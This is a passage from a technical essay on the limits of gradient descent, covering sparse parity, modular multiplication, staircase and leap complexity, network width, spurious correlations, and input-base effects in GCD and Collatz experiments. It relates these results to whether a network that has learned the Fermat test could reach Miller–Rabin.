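| 16 bits | 63 | 4.8 × 10^9 |
| 32 bits | Below 1 | 74,000 |

The bound depends heavily on the precision factor. At 16 bits, which is common in training, the bound for ten secret bits is only about 60 examples, barely more than the 44 labels any method would need to single out one set among 1.7 × 10^13. So the proposition does not explain why the transformer failed with 100,000 examples. The proposition also covers only training that updates one weight at a time on fresh examples, while the transformer updated all its weights at once and went through the same examples 1,000 times. The bound becomes informative for larger secret sets, where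 the minimum number of examples is very high even with precise slopes.

### Why networks still learn small parities

Networks do learn parities when k and n are small. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak and colleagues (2022) found that a variety of networks could learn them in roughly n^O(k) steps, with an exponent that grows in proportion to k. This is close to the minimum that statistical-query bounds allow. Accuracy stayed at chance for a long time and then rose abruptly. Their analysis shows that gradient descent was steadily strengthening the right solution rather than just searching at random until it found the answer, although the loss and accuracy did not show this progress.

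This is possible because a neuron does not itself compute a parity. For example, a neuron that takes a majority vote of three bits computes

(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃) / 2

and so has a correlation of −1/2 with their parity. A vote of many bits overlaps slightly with a large number of parities at once. According to Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, the resulting signal at the start of training is of order n^(−(k−1)/2) for the secret bits and n^(−(k+1)/2) for the others. With three secret bits among 100, that is about 1/100 against 1/10,000, a difference that training can pick up. With ten, both are too small to show up in any practical batch.

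Uneven inputs give a much stronger signal. Suppose each of the 100 bits is independently 0 nine times out of ten, so x_i averages 0.8. Each of the ten secret bits then has a correlation of about 0.08 with the label, while the other bits have none. A few thousand examples are enough to identify the secret bits. Real data such as text and pictures are far from uniform, so a parity-like rule may be easier to find in them. But random 100-digit numbers are close to uniform, so unevenness is unlikely to help with primality.

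### One fixed target

Proposition 1 and the statistical-query bounds are worst-case results about families of targets, so a given procedure might still learn a particular parity. No bound can rule out learning a single function under every training procedure, because training could start from weights that already compute it. The Fermat test and Miller–Rabin are single functions, so these bounds do not apply to them.

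Shoshani and Shamir prove a result for individual parities by also fixing the type of network and the training method. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons with normally distributed initial weights, and each training step adds normally distributed noise. Such a network can compute the parity of k bits exactly with k + 1 neurons, but the number of training steps needed to make any real progress grows exponentially with k. This holds even for the parity of all the input bits, where there is no secret set to find.

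Gradient descent may not find the solution because, at almost every random setting of the weights, the part of the gradient that depends on the target is exponentially small, so training is close to a random walk. A few settings do have usable gradients, such as equal weights on all k bits and zero on the rest, but the random walk is very unlikely to reach one.

The theorem applies only to very large parities. For a network of the minimum width, noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a million steps, k must be at least about 2,200. Networks fail on much smaller parities in practice, so the theorem supports this explanation of those failures but does not prove it. The set-up also matters. Shoshani and Shamir cite earlier work by Abbe and Boix-Adserà in which a network with a different activation function and whole-number initial weights learned to predict parities slightly better than chance.

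A target can be hard to learn even if training has no bad local minima. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* shows this with a tree-shaped network that can compute the parity of all n inputs. From a half-learned state, the loss can fall along a path, but at first it falls only in proportion to the distance raised to the power n/2 or higher. For 100 bits and a distance of 0.1, this factor is at most 10^(−50).

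### What exact gradient descent could do

Gradient descent can learn much more if the designer is free to choose an unusual network. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that stochastic gradient descent can learn parities from specially chosen initial weights. In such a construction, the network uses its weights as memory, and the training updates carry out another algorithm, such as one that solves the linear equations. The paper also shows that gradient descent with small amounts of added noise cannot learn parities in polynomially many steps.

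Abbe, Kamath and colleagues worked out how precise the slopes need to be for gradient descent to imitate any learning algorithm that works from examples. If the slopes lie between −1 and 1 and the computer rounds them to multiples of ρ, gradient descent with batches of B examples can do this when Bρ is below 1/8. But when B is much larger than log(n)/ρ², gradient descent can do no more than a statistical-query learner.

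With a batch of 1,000, imitating any learning algorithm requires ρ to be below 1/8,000, which takes about 13 bits of precision. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is precise enough, so rounding is probably not the main reason that networks fail on parity. A more likely reason is that nobody trains the specially built networks that these proofs need. In an experiment from *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, a network with random initial weights could not learn to tell whether a picture contained an odd or even number of black dots.

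### Multiplication modulo a large prime

Parity may look like a special case, but modular multiplication, the basic operation of the Fermat test, causes similar trouble. Takhanov, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2023; published in 2025), in *Gradient Descent Fails to Learn High-frequency Functions and Modular Arithmetic*, studied targets of the form

a × x mod p

where p is a large prime and a is a secret multiplier. The network receives x and has to produce the result or one of its bits.

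For p = 7, multiplying 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 by 2 gives the remainders 2, 4, 6, 1, 3, 5 after division by 7, and multiplying them by 3 gives 3, 6, 2, 5, 1, 4. The correlation between these two lists is only −0.2. Some pairs of multipliers are strongly related (the remainders for a and p − a always add up to p), but the average correlation shrinks roughly as 1/√p.

If the targets are nearly uncorrelated, the gradient carries little information about which one the network is learning. Takhanov and colleagues measured this by holding the weights fixed and calculating how much the gradient varies from one multiplier to another. They prove that, as the prime p grows, this variance shrinks at least as fast as 1/√p, apart from logarithmic factors, and their experiments suggest a faster rate of about 1/p. When p is large, the gradient is therefore nearly the same whatever the secret multiplier is.

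They also trained a network with 1,000 neurons in each hidden layer to predict the last bit of the result. It went through its training examples 2,000 times, and its chances of success fell as the prime got longer. The theorem alone would not rule out success for fairly short primes, because it implies only that learning needs more than about p^(1/6) steps, again ignoring logarithmic factors. That is about 100 steps for a 40-bit prime but more than 10^16 for a 100-digit one. As with parity, another method is easy. Anyone who knows p can find a from one complete example by dividing the result by x modulo p.

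This theorem may help explain why repeated squaring is hard to discover, although it does not apply directly to the Fermat test, which has no secret multiplier. When n is large, a small mistake in one multiplication usually leads to a final remainder that looks unrelated to the right one, so a nearly correct calculation is no better than a wrong one.

### Learning a complex target in steps

These targets are hard because no part of the solution lowers the loss noticeably on its own. In *The staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2021), the parts do help. One such target is

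x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄

The target's last term is the parity of four bits. A network would take a long time to learn that term alone, but here x₁ correlates with the target, so the network learns x₁ quickly. Among inputs with x₁ = +1, the next term, x₁x₂, is simply x₂. A neuron that already responds to x₁ therefore has a clear gradient for x₂, and the same happens with x₃ and then x₄. The paper proves that a layer-by-layer training method learns targets of this kind in polynomial time. In its experiments, standard networks trained by stochastic gradient descent learned them too.

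Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz measure the difficulty of such targets by their "leap". To find it, write the target as a sum of products of bits and arrange the products in the best possible order. The leap L is the largest number of new bits that any product adds to those before it. They conjecture that training takes about n^(L−1) steps, or about n steps if L is 1. For 100 input bits, leaving out constants and logarithms, this gives:

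| Target | Leap | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 1 | 10^2 |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | 10^6 |
| Product of ten bits | 10 | 10^18 |
| Product of ten bits, plus the product of the first five | 5 | 10^8 |

Adding one intermediate term to the product of ten bits cuts the estimate from 10^18 steps to 10^8.

Abbe and colleagues have proved a version of the conjecture only for some targets, with normally distributed inputs, two-layer networks and a modified training procedure. In an experiment with 100 random bits, they trained a network of 300 neurons on a target whose four terms used 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits. The network learned one term after another, and the error dropped each time, with long flat stretches in between. *Chain-of-Sketch* (2024) reports a similar progression from easier to harder parts in a model trained on visual reasoning tasks.

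### When a shortcut is a step towards the stronger solution

The leap can be very different for two stronger solutions that extend the same shortcut. Suppose the input has 100 random bits and the shortcut copies x₁. One stronger solution reverses the answer when x₂ and x₃ are both −1. Another reverses it when x₂ is −1 and P is −1, where P is the product of ten other bits. Either edit takes one line of code, and the shortcut is right on three quarters of inputs in both cases. As sums of products, the two targets are

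- (x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ − x₁x₂x₃) / 2
- (x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁P − x₁x₂P) / 2

The network can learn x₁ early in both cases. The target without P has leap 1, so learning x₁ helps the network reach the stronger solution. The target with P has leap 10, because P adds ten new bits at once, and knowing x₁ does not help the network find them. If the conjecture covers these targets (it allows for exceptions with special coefficients), learning takes on the order of 100 steps without P and 10^18 steps with P.

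The leap does not depend on how large each term is, which matters when disagreement inputs are rare. Suppose the correct answer is x₁, except that it reverses when 20 particular other bits are all −1. The shortcut of always answering x₁ is then wrong on about one input in a million. This target also has leap 1, but every term except x₁ has a coefficient of only about two in a million. There is a path from the shortcut to the stronger solution, but the slopes along it are tiny.

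A network can also learn all the parts of a task without using them as steps. In *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms*, Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues (2024) trained language models from scratch on four composite tasks and their sub-tasks. In one task, the model had to follow a chain of words, each beginning with the last two letters of the one before, and output the word to the right of each word in the chain. The sub-tasks included copying, copying in reverse and following the chain.

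A model with 150 million parameters learned all the sub-tasks but needed about a million examples for the full task, roughly ten times as many as for all the sub-tasks together. Learning the sub-tasks at the same time made no significant difference.

The sub-tasks were separate exercises, so doing well on them did not by itself lower the loss on the full task. When Thomm and colleagues added extra losses that rewarded partial results on the full task, a model with 28 million parameters learned it from 300,000 examples, whereas the larger model had scored zero with the same number of examples. This suggests that learning part of a solution helps more when it lowers the loss on the same inputs as the full task. A shortcut lowers the loss on those inputs, but the network still has to find the correction.

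The leap gives no useful number for primality, because primality is not a sum of a few products of bits, but similar reasoning applies informally. A network that runs the Fermat test by repeated squaring could add Miller–Rabin's comparisons one at a time, and each would expose more Carmichael numbers as composite. For example, checking the 280th power exposes 561 for half of the bases that share no factor with it. The Fermat test should be a good step towards Miller–Rabin, except that only the rare Carmichael numbers contribute to the slopes. The Fermat test is a much worse step towards AKS, because a loop with only half of its multiplications replaced by polynomial ones would probably be no better than the Fermat test.

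Learning the Fermat test may be harder than going from it to Miller–Rabin. Checks for small factors lower the loss but have little in common with repeated squaring, and stopping the squaring halfway gives a remainder with no obvious relation to whether n is prime.

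## How the number of parameters matters

"Number of parameters" can mean how many numbers it takes to specify a solution, or how many weights the network has. A solution that takes more numbers to specify is usually harder to learn, but gradient descent often finds a given solution more easily when the network has more weights.

### What a stronger test adds

Christiano's hope for the primality example depends on the size of the solution. If gradient descent has found the Fermat test, he would like to write a stronger test as an addition to it, using fewer parameters than the Fermat test itself needed. In his simplified example, the addition is a list of places in the Fermat test where a fixed choice should become a random one. The example meets his criterion if this list takes fewer parameters than the Fermat test.

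We can restate this as a comparison of description lengths. Let L(F) be the number of bits needed to write down the Fermat test, and let L(S | F) be the number needed to write down the stronger test S for someone who already has F. This second quantity is a conditional description length, and the criterion is

L(S | F) < L(F)

The comparison is with F because training has already found F. A search that can find L(F) bits from scratch should also be able to find a smaller number of further bits, as long as the difficulty depends mainly on the number of bits. In a looser version that Christiano gave later, a general program takes the learned model, an explanation of how it works and a string of advice, and returns a procedure that separates primes from Carmichael numbers. The advice has to be shorter than the model and the explanation together.

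Making a fixed choice random helps in one case, a Fermat test that always uses base 2. Replacing the 2 with a random number takes only a few characters of code. Running the new version several times catches most of the composites that base 2 misses, but not the Carmichael numbers.

The AKS test changes the program in the same place, replacing the base with X + a. This edit is short in a language whose multiplication sign also works on polynomials. In other languages, the edit must also define polynomial multiplication, which may make it longer than the Fermat test itself. Whether AKS meets the criterion therefore depends on the language, and nobody knows which language best describes what is short for a network.

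### The same check in two programs

For Miller–Rabin, the size of the addition depends on how the Fermat test calculates its power. This Python program computes a^(n−1) modulo n and compares it with 1:

```
def test(n, a):
    x = 1
    for bit in bin(n-1)[2:]:
        y = x*x % n
        x = y*a % n if bit == '1' else y
    return x == 1
```

This is ordinary repeated squaring, which reads the binary digits of n − 1 from left to right. For n = 561, the exponent 560 is 1000110000 in binary, so the program computes the powers of a with exponents 1, 2, 4, 8, 17, 35, 70, 140, 280 and 560. Miller–Rabin inspects the last five of these. One more line, placed just after the squaring, is enough to turn the program into Miller–Rabin:

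```
if y == 1 and 1 < x < n-1: return False
```

The line rejects n if it finds a number other than 1 and n − 1 whose square is 1 modulo n. With base 2 and n = 561, it finds 67. It also checks the earlier squarings, which is harmless because such a number proves that n is composite at any step.

Without indentation, the Fermat test program is 100 characters long and the new line is 39. At 7 bits per character, the program takes 700 bits and the new line takes 273, so this version easily meets Christiano's criterion.

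Another standard program reads the digits from right to left:

```
def test(n, a):
    x, e = 1, n-1
    while e:
        if e % 2: x = x*a % n
        a = a*a % n
        e = e//2
    return x == 1
```

For 561, it uses the same number of multiplications and returns the same answer for every base, but it repeatedly squares the base and multiplies together the squares it needs. Since 560 = 16 + 32 + 512, it computes the powers with exponents 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512. It multiplies the 16th and 32nd powers to get the 48th, and multiplies that by the 512th to get the 560th. It never computes the 35th, 70th, 140th or 280th power.

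Adding the same check to the squaring step of this program achieves much less. It exposes a composite only if squaring the base repeatedly leads to 1, which is rare when the prime factors are large. These are the numbers of bases for which the check exposes two Carmichael numbers:

| Carmichael number | Bases with no common factor | Exposed, left to right | Exposed, right to left |
|---|---|---|---|
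| 561 | 320 | 310 | 62 |
| 1729 | 1,296 | 1,134 | 14 |

A programmer can turn the right-to-left program into the full Miller–Rabin test by halving n − 1 until it is odd, running the old loop on the result, and then adding a second loop that squares and checks. In the same style of code, this edit adds 108 characters to an 89-character program. It does not meet the criterion, though a cleverer edit may be shorter.

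The distance to the stronger test therefore depends on which version of the Fermat test a network has learned. Nobody could tell which from the network's answers, because the two versions give the same answer on every input.

### Why a short addition can still be hard to find

Christiano concedes that a short addition may still be harder for gradient descent to learn than the Fermat test. Parity, for example, can have a short description that is hard to find. Given a program that computes the parity of any listed bits, specifying ten secret positions among 100 takes only about 44 bits. That is about a sixth of the length of the Miller–Rabin line, yet the transformer that Singhal and colleagues trained on this task did no better than chance. Description length measures how many alternatives there are, but not whether a nearly correct one lowers the loss.

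The Miller–Rabin line has a similar problem. Suppose a network has learned all of it except the comparison with n − 1, so that it rejects n whenever a number other than 1 squares to 1. For a prime n, the sequence of squarings passes through n − 1 for at least half of the bases, and the network would reject n for all those bases. This would make it far worse than the plain Fermat test. Adding the checks one squaring at a time might still help, but each check has to be nearly complete before it helps.

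### Networks large enough to hold a solution but not to find it

Experiments on network size are easiest to interpret when we know the smallest network that can do the task. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead, is a good example. A cell is alive at the next step if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive now, or if exactly two are and the cell itself is alive.

Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, chose weights by hand for a network that computes one step perfectly. It has 25 weights, counting the constants that each neuron adds. Let N be the number of live neighbours, and let C be 1 if the cell is alive and 0 if it is dead. The network first computes

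A = max(0, N + C − 2)

B = max(0, N + 0.1 × C − 3)

and then max(0, A − 10B). A last step turns the result into a prediction. The cases near the boundary are:

| Live neighbours | Cell now | A | B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Dead | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Alive | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Dead | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Alive | 2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 4 | Dead | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Alive | 3 | 1.1 | 0 |

Springer and Kenyon then trained 64 networks of this size from random weights, each on a million random boards, and only three learned the rule. More than half succeeded once the network was three times as wide (85 weights by direct count). For more than half to predict two steps ahead, the networks had to be four times the minimal width. For three to five steps, even 24 times the minimal width was not enough.

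Some of the wider networks that failed ended up predicting that every cell would be dead. This prediction is right for about 86 per cent of cells on boards like those in the experiment, where the share of live cells varied randomly from board to board.

Whether the smallest networks learned the rule depended heavily on their initial weights. Springer and Kenyon took initial weights that had led to success and flipped the sign of one at random, and about 20 per cent of the new runs failed. Success also depended on the training boards. When 35 per cent of the cells were alive on average, 14 per cent of the smallest networks learned the rule, about three times the original rate. This is probably because such boards produce nearly the largest possible number of live cells at the next step, and so contain more examples of cells surviving or coming to life.

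Springer and Kenyon relate their results to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Frankle and Carbin proposed in 2018. According to this hypothesis, a large network learns well because one of its many small parts, or "tickets", happens to start with suitable weights. The smallest sufficient network has only one ticket.

The difficulty may not be specific to gradient descent. *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning* (2024) used the same minimal design and found no run that learned to predict three or more steps. It mentions similar behaviour with genetic algorithms and other gradient-free methods, but gives no figures.

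Changing the activation function can also make training succeed more often, without adding weights. In *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics*, Ahmed and Davis (2026) kept the network at its minimal width and compared activation functions. With ReLU, none of 16 runs succeeded, which is consistent with the earlier rate of three in 64. With a function that squares its input, 15 of 16 runs succeeded, and the network still had only 25 weights. A quadratic function with adjustable coefficients brought the number of trainable parameters to 34 and succeeded in all 128 runs.

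The form of the rule suggests why. A cell needs a middling number of live neighbours, neither too few nor too many, and a quadratic function can pick out a middle range directly. For example,

(N + C/2 − 3)²

is at most 0.25 if the cell will be alive and at least 1 if it will be dead. A single squared sum therefore does the work of A and B together. In this case, changing the building blocks made the solution shorter to specify and also much easier to find.

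### Width as a parallel search

*Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) studied the effect of width on a larger scale, with about 200,000 training runs on sparse parity. The inputs had between 50 and 300 bits, of which three or four were secret. The networks had one hidden layer of 10 to 100,000 neurons, and the training sets ranged from 100 examples to a million. Each combination of settings had 50 runs. A run counted as a success if its error on new examples fell to 10 per cent or less within 100,000 steps.

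Widening the network never reduced the share of successful runs by more than chance could explain. Wide networks also succeeded with training sets from which narrow ones learned nothing. If the main danger of a large network were memorising its examples, wider networks would be expected to do worse.

Edelman and colleagues explain the benefit by lucky neurons. Suppose there are 100 input bits, four of them secret, and each neuron starts out connected to 20 bits at random. About one neuron in 809 is connected to all four secret bits. Leaving out constants, such a neuron can identify them from about 20³ = 8,000 examples, whereas a neuron connected to every bit needs about 100³, or a million. The chance of having at least one lucky neuron rises quickly with width:

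| Neurons | Chance of at least one lucky neuron |
|---|---|
| 100 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 71% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.99% |

The proof requires neurons to start out connected to only a few inputs. In practice they usually start out connected to every input, and in the experiments, making those networks wider also helped.

In a smaller experiment, Edelman and colleagues trained a network of 100 neurons, kept only the five with the largest weights, and reset those five to their initial values. The five learned the parity quickly when trained again on their own, but most groups of five neurons with new random weights did not.

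Edelman and colleagues also prove a limit on what size can achieve. In their model of gradient descent with worst-case errors in the slopes, the product of the numbers of parameters, steps and examples must exceed about half the number of possible secret sets times the desired chance of success. For ten secret bits among 100 and a 50% chance of success, that is about 4.3 trillion. The 75-million-parameter transformer that failed on this task had 100,000 training examples, so it passed this threshold at its first step, which shows that passing it does not guarantee success. The weights of an ordinary transformer are not millions of separate searches, and the systematic experiments covered no more than four secret bits.

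### When a larger network relies more on the shortcut

In the Game of Life and in sparse parity, no simpler rule fits the training data, so extra width mainly gives the network more chances to find the right one. But a larger network can be less likely to find the right rule when a shortcut fits most of the data and the network has enough capacity to memorise the rest.

*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) used two sets of pictures with a built-in shortcut. In Waterbirds, most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. The researchers measured each model's error on the group it did worst on, such as water birds on land. They also weighted the rare groups more heavily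 in the loss, so that every group counted equally in training.

| Data set | Error on the worst group, best small model | Error on the worst group, large models |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |

The large models made no errors on the training pictures and had a lower average error on new pictures than the small models. Without extra weight on the rare groups, models of every size did badly on those groups. The experiment therefore shows that a large model can prevent the extra weight from correcting the shortcut, but it doesn't show that size causes the problem.

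Sagawa and colleagues suggest that large models tend to learn the solution that requires memorising the fewest examples. Their artificial dataset had 3,000 examples. Each contained 100 numbers that indicated the correct label with a lot of noise, and another 100 that indicated a second attribute with little noise. The attribute matched the label in 90 per cent of examples. The average of the first 100 numbers indicates the wrong label about 16 per cent of the time, so a model that used only those numbers would have to memorise about 476 examples. A model that used only the attribute would have to memorise only the 300 examples where it differs from the label.

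The large models relied on the attribute, and their error on the worst group levelled off at about 55 per cent, compared with 28.5 per cent for the best small model. When the attribute matched the label only half the time, a model that used it had to memorise 1,500 examples. Using the noisy numbers instead required less memorisation, and the large models did better on the worst group than all the small ones.

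This also explains why extra weight on the rare groups stops working. Once a model fits every training example, the extra weight has no errors left to multiply. Removing examples from the common groups does work, because it changes how many examples the model has to memorise. Sagawa and colleagues kept only 3.4 per cent of the CelebA training pictures to make the groups equal in size. A large model trained on those pictures had an error of 15.1 per cent on the worst group, compared with 25.6 per cent for the best small model. Its average error was similar.

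*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves for a regression model that relying on a spurious feature can lower the error on new examples from the training distribution. A larger model can therefore have a better average score while depending more on the background.

Primality meets only some of these conditions. In the artificial data, the correct feature is noisy, so a network that uses it must still memorise the examples it gets wrong, whereas Miller–Rabin with enough bases leaves almost nothing to memorise. But memorising nine Carmichael numbers at 30 bits each takes only 270 bits, about as many as the extra line in the left-to-right program. A random sample would need about 14 million numbers below a billion to include nine. With fewer than nine Carmichael numbers in the sample, a large network that already ran the Fermat test could fit every example with the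 fewest extra bits by memorising the exceptions. A small network might have no room for them, but nine errors in 14 million would barely affect its loss. Giving Carmichael numbers extra weight would increase the pressure to learn a better test, but the developer would first have to know which numbers they are.

### Different outcomes from the same training

Two networks of the same size, trained on the same data, can also learn different rules. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens by training hundreds of small transformers at each size. Networks of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the examples.

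In one task, networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some runs adding the longer numbers well and others failing almost completely. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common score jumped from low to high. A researcher who trained one network at each size could therefore see either a sudden breakthrough or a steady improvement, depending on the random seeds.

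Width could not make up for missing depth. Single-layer networks, however wide, were perfect on numbers of the lengths in the training data but always failed on longer ones. In a second task, which involved counting, average accuracy fell over part of the size range as the networks grew, because fewer runs succeeded and not because the successful runs got worse.

In the experiment closest to the choice between a shortcut and a stronger solution, networks learned to turn English statements into questions, such as "The dog will sleep" into "Will the dog sleep?" One rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front. A simpler rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The two rules agree on this sentence but not on "The dog that can bark will sleep", for which the simpler rule gives "Can the dog that bark will sleep?" All the questions in the training data fitted both rules, although other sentences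 in the data contained hints about sentence structure.

Zhao and colleagues trained 80 networks at each depth and tested them on sentences where the rules disagree. Most three-layer networks scored around 70 per cent, so they followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100 per cent, but some scored zero because they had learned the simpler rule just as thoroughly. The larger networks followed a single rule more consistently, and the seed determined which rule that was.

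The evidence from larger language models is weaker. Pretraining many of them from scratch would have cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took two Qwen2.5 models, reset their last attention layer and output layer to random values 80 times, and continued training each copy. One tenth of the new training data consisted of multiple-choice questions. The copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into a group that almost never gave a valid answer and a group that scored at least 25 per cent, the level of random guessing. The copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model all scored around that level or above. But the larger model also went through the data five times and the smaller one only twice, so size may not be the only reason for the difference.

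When the outcome depends on the seed, a developer can train several networks and keep the best. At the success rate Springer and Kenyon measured, the developer would need to train 63 of the smallest Game of Life networks to have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. Five networks three times as wide would do at least as well, with 425 weights in total instead of 1,575. The developer can quickly find out which Game of Life networks succeeded by testing them on a random board, but in the grammar task the test would have to use disagreement inputs.

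## How input format and architecture change what is learned

A developer chooses the format of a network's inputs as well as its size and seed. A function that depends on a single symbol in one format can depend on every symbol in another.

### Divisibility in two bases

In base 10, a number is a multiple of 5 exactly when its last digit is 0 or 5. Knowing only the last digit doesn't help identify multiples of 3, because divisibility by 3 depends on every digit. Each power of 10 is one more than a multiple of 3, so a number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by 3.

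In base 3, the two checks swap places. The digits are 0, 1 and 2, and they count ones, threes, nines, twenty-sevens and so on. A number is a multiple of 3 exactly when it ends in 0, but checking for 5 now takes every digit. The powers 1, 3, 9 and 27 leave remainders of 1, 3, 4 and 2 after division by 5, and the same four remainders then repeat. For example, 50 is 1212 in base 3. Reading from the right, the weighted sum is

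2 × 1 + 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 15

which is a multiple of 5, as 50 is.

| Check | Base 10 | Base 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple of 5 | Last digit is 0 or 5 | Weighted sum of all digits is a multiple of 5 |
| Multiple of 3 | Sum of all digits is a multiple of 3 | Last digit is 0 |

If f divides B^k, the last k digits of a number in base B determine whether the number is divisible by f. In base 10, two digits are enough for 4 and three for 8, but no fixed number of digits is enough for 7. The same line of code can check a remainder whatever the base, but a network that reads digits has to work out divisibility from those digits, which is much harder when the answer depends on all of them.

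### Greatest common divisors

In *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, Charton (2024) trained small transformers to find the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers, which is the largest number that divides both. The GCD of 160 and 120, for example, is 40. The numbers went up to a million, and Charton varied the base he wrote them in. He measured accuracy on random pairs and counted how many of the GCDs from 1 to 100 each network could predict.

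| Base | Accuracy, uniform training | GCDs learned | Accuracy, more small numbers in training | GCDs learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6% | 7 | 94.4% | 25 |
| 10 | 84.7% | 13 | 97.6% | 48 |
| 11 | 61.8% | 2 | 97.4% | 43 |
| 30 | 94.7% | 27 | 98.2% | 56 |
| 420 | 96.8% | 38 | 98.1% | 59 |

With uniform training, the base almost completely determined what a network learned. In base 10, the network learned the thirteen GCDs up to 100 that are products of one of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 with one of 1, 5 and 25. For every pair, it answered with the largest of these thirteen numbers that divides the true GCD, so it gave 4 for a GCD of 12, 5 for a GCD of 15, and 1 for a GCD of 7. In base 2, where the last digits show divisibility only by powers of 2, the answer for a GCD of 15 was 1.

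This rule also explains the accuracy. Two random numbers have GCD k with probability 6/(π²k²), which is 61 per cent for k = 1. The probabilities for the thirteen learned GCDs add up to 84.3 per cent, close to the measured 84.7. The base 11 network learned only 1 and 11, so it did barely better than always answering 1. The base 30 network was right on 94.7 per cent of random pairs although it had learned only 27 of the first 100 GCDs. Random pairs are a weak test because large GCDs are rare.

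Network size made almost no difference. In base 30, a network with under 300,000 parameters scored 93.3 per cent and one with 714 million scored 93.4 per cent. None of the networks learned anything like Euclid's algorithm, which repeatedly takes remainders and works for every pair of whole numbers in every base.

The right-hand columns show the effect of sampling. When Charton drew numbers uniformly up to a million, nine in ten were above 100,000, so the networks almost never saw pairs of small numbers such as 6 and 9. He then drew them uniformly on a logarithmic scale, which gives as many one-digit numbers as six-digit ones, and still evaluated the networks on uniform pairs. The base 10 network also learned to recognise factors such as 3, 7 and 11. Charton suggests that memorising easy cases helps a network with harder ones. The networks still followed the fixed rule, but with a longer list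 of learned GCDs.

The count rose to as many as 91 when the rare GCDs were also made more common in training. But when all GCDs were made equally common, accuracy in base 10 fell from 81 to 6 per cent between one round of training and the next. The network still could not tell apart pairs with GCDs 1, 3, 7, 9 and so on, and gave nearly all of them the same answer. In ordinary data, 1 is by far the most common GCD in that group, so answering 1 gives the lowest loss. Once all were equally common, no single answer was best, and the network's answer changed from 1 to 11 or 19, and then to 73.

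A well-chosen base helps only with divisors fixed in advance, so it does not help with the Fermat test, where the modulus changes with every input.

### An algorithm learned up to a certain length

In a later experiment, networks learned most of an algorithm but stopped its loops too early. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, used a calculation from the Collatz problem, a famous open question about sequences of whole numbers. It starts from an odd number n and has two loops:

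1. While n is odd, replace it with (3n + 1)/2.
2. While n is even, halve it.

Starting from 7, the first loop runs three times, giving 11, 17 and 26, and the second runs once, giving the output, 13.

Charton and Narayanan trained 56 transformers of the same design, one for each base from 2 to 57, on about 300 million odd numbers up to a trillion. Their accuracy clustered at a few levels:

| Bases | Accuracy | Loop lengths learned (first loop, second loop) |
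|---|---|---|
| 16, 24, 32 | 99.7% | Nearly all that occur |
| 7, 21, 27 and others | 70–71% | The four below, plus (1, 3), (2, 2) and (4, 1) |
| 5, 13, 19 and others | 55–56% | (1, 1), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 1) |
| 11 | 37% | (1, 1) and (2, 1) |
| 3 | 25% | (1, 1) |

Loops of lengths a and b occur together with probability 1/2^(a+b), which explains the accuracy levels. The pair (1, 1) makes up 25 per cent of inputs, and adding (2, 1) brings the total to 37.5 per cent. Each network was right on over 95 per cent of inputs in the groups it had learned and under 1 per cent of the others. Networks in every base learned the groups in the same order.

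The base matters because the last binary digits of n determine both loop lengths. The first loop runs once for each consecutive 1 at the end of n's binary form, so it runs three times for 7 (111). In base 16 or 32, the last few symbols encode these binary digits directly. In an odd base, even telling whether a number is odd requires every digit.

In odd bases, about 70 per cent of wrong answers were the right answer multiplied by a power of 2, such as 2, 4 or 8, because the network had stopped halving too soon. For example, starting from 53, the first loop runs once and gives 80, which is then halved four times, to 40, 20, 10 and 5. The base 27 network had learned to halve at most three times after a single pass through the first loop, so by this pattern it would answer 10. Across all bases, in more than 90 per cent of failures the network did the correct calculation but with the wrong loop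 lengths.

Charton and Narayanan conclude that the arithmetic was easy and controlling the loops was hard. The networks learned a procedure that is right for short loops and wrong for identifiable longer ones, which makes it a shortcut solution, and it shares nearly all its steps with the correct algorithm. Charton and Narayanan say that the networks "do not rely on shortcuts", but they use the word to mean superficial statistical patterns. The learned procedure is one of the closest experimental parallels to a network that learns the Fermat test and misses Miller–Rabin.

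Long loops are rare, which could explain why the networks failed on them. Charton and Narayanan therefore trained new networks on data with many more long first loops. Accuracy fell to almost zero in odd bases, and the effect was mixed in even bases. Training on more inputs where the shortcut and the full algorithm disagree did not lead these networks to learn the full algorithm, even though a similar change had helped greatly with GCDs.

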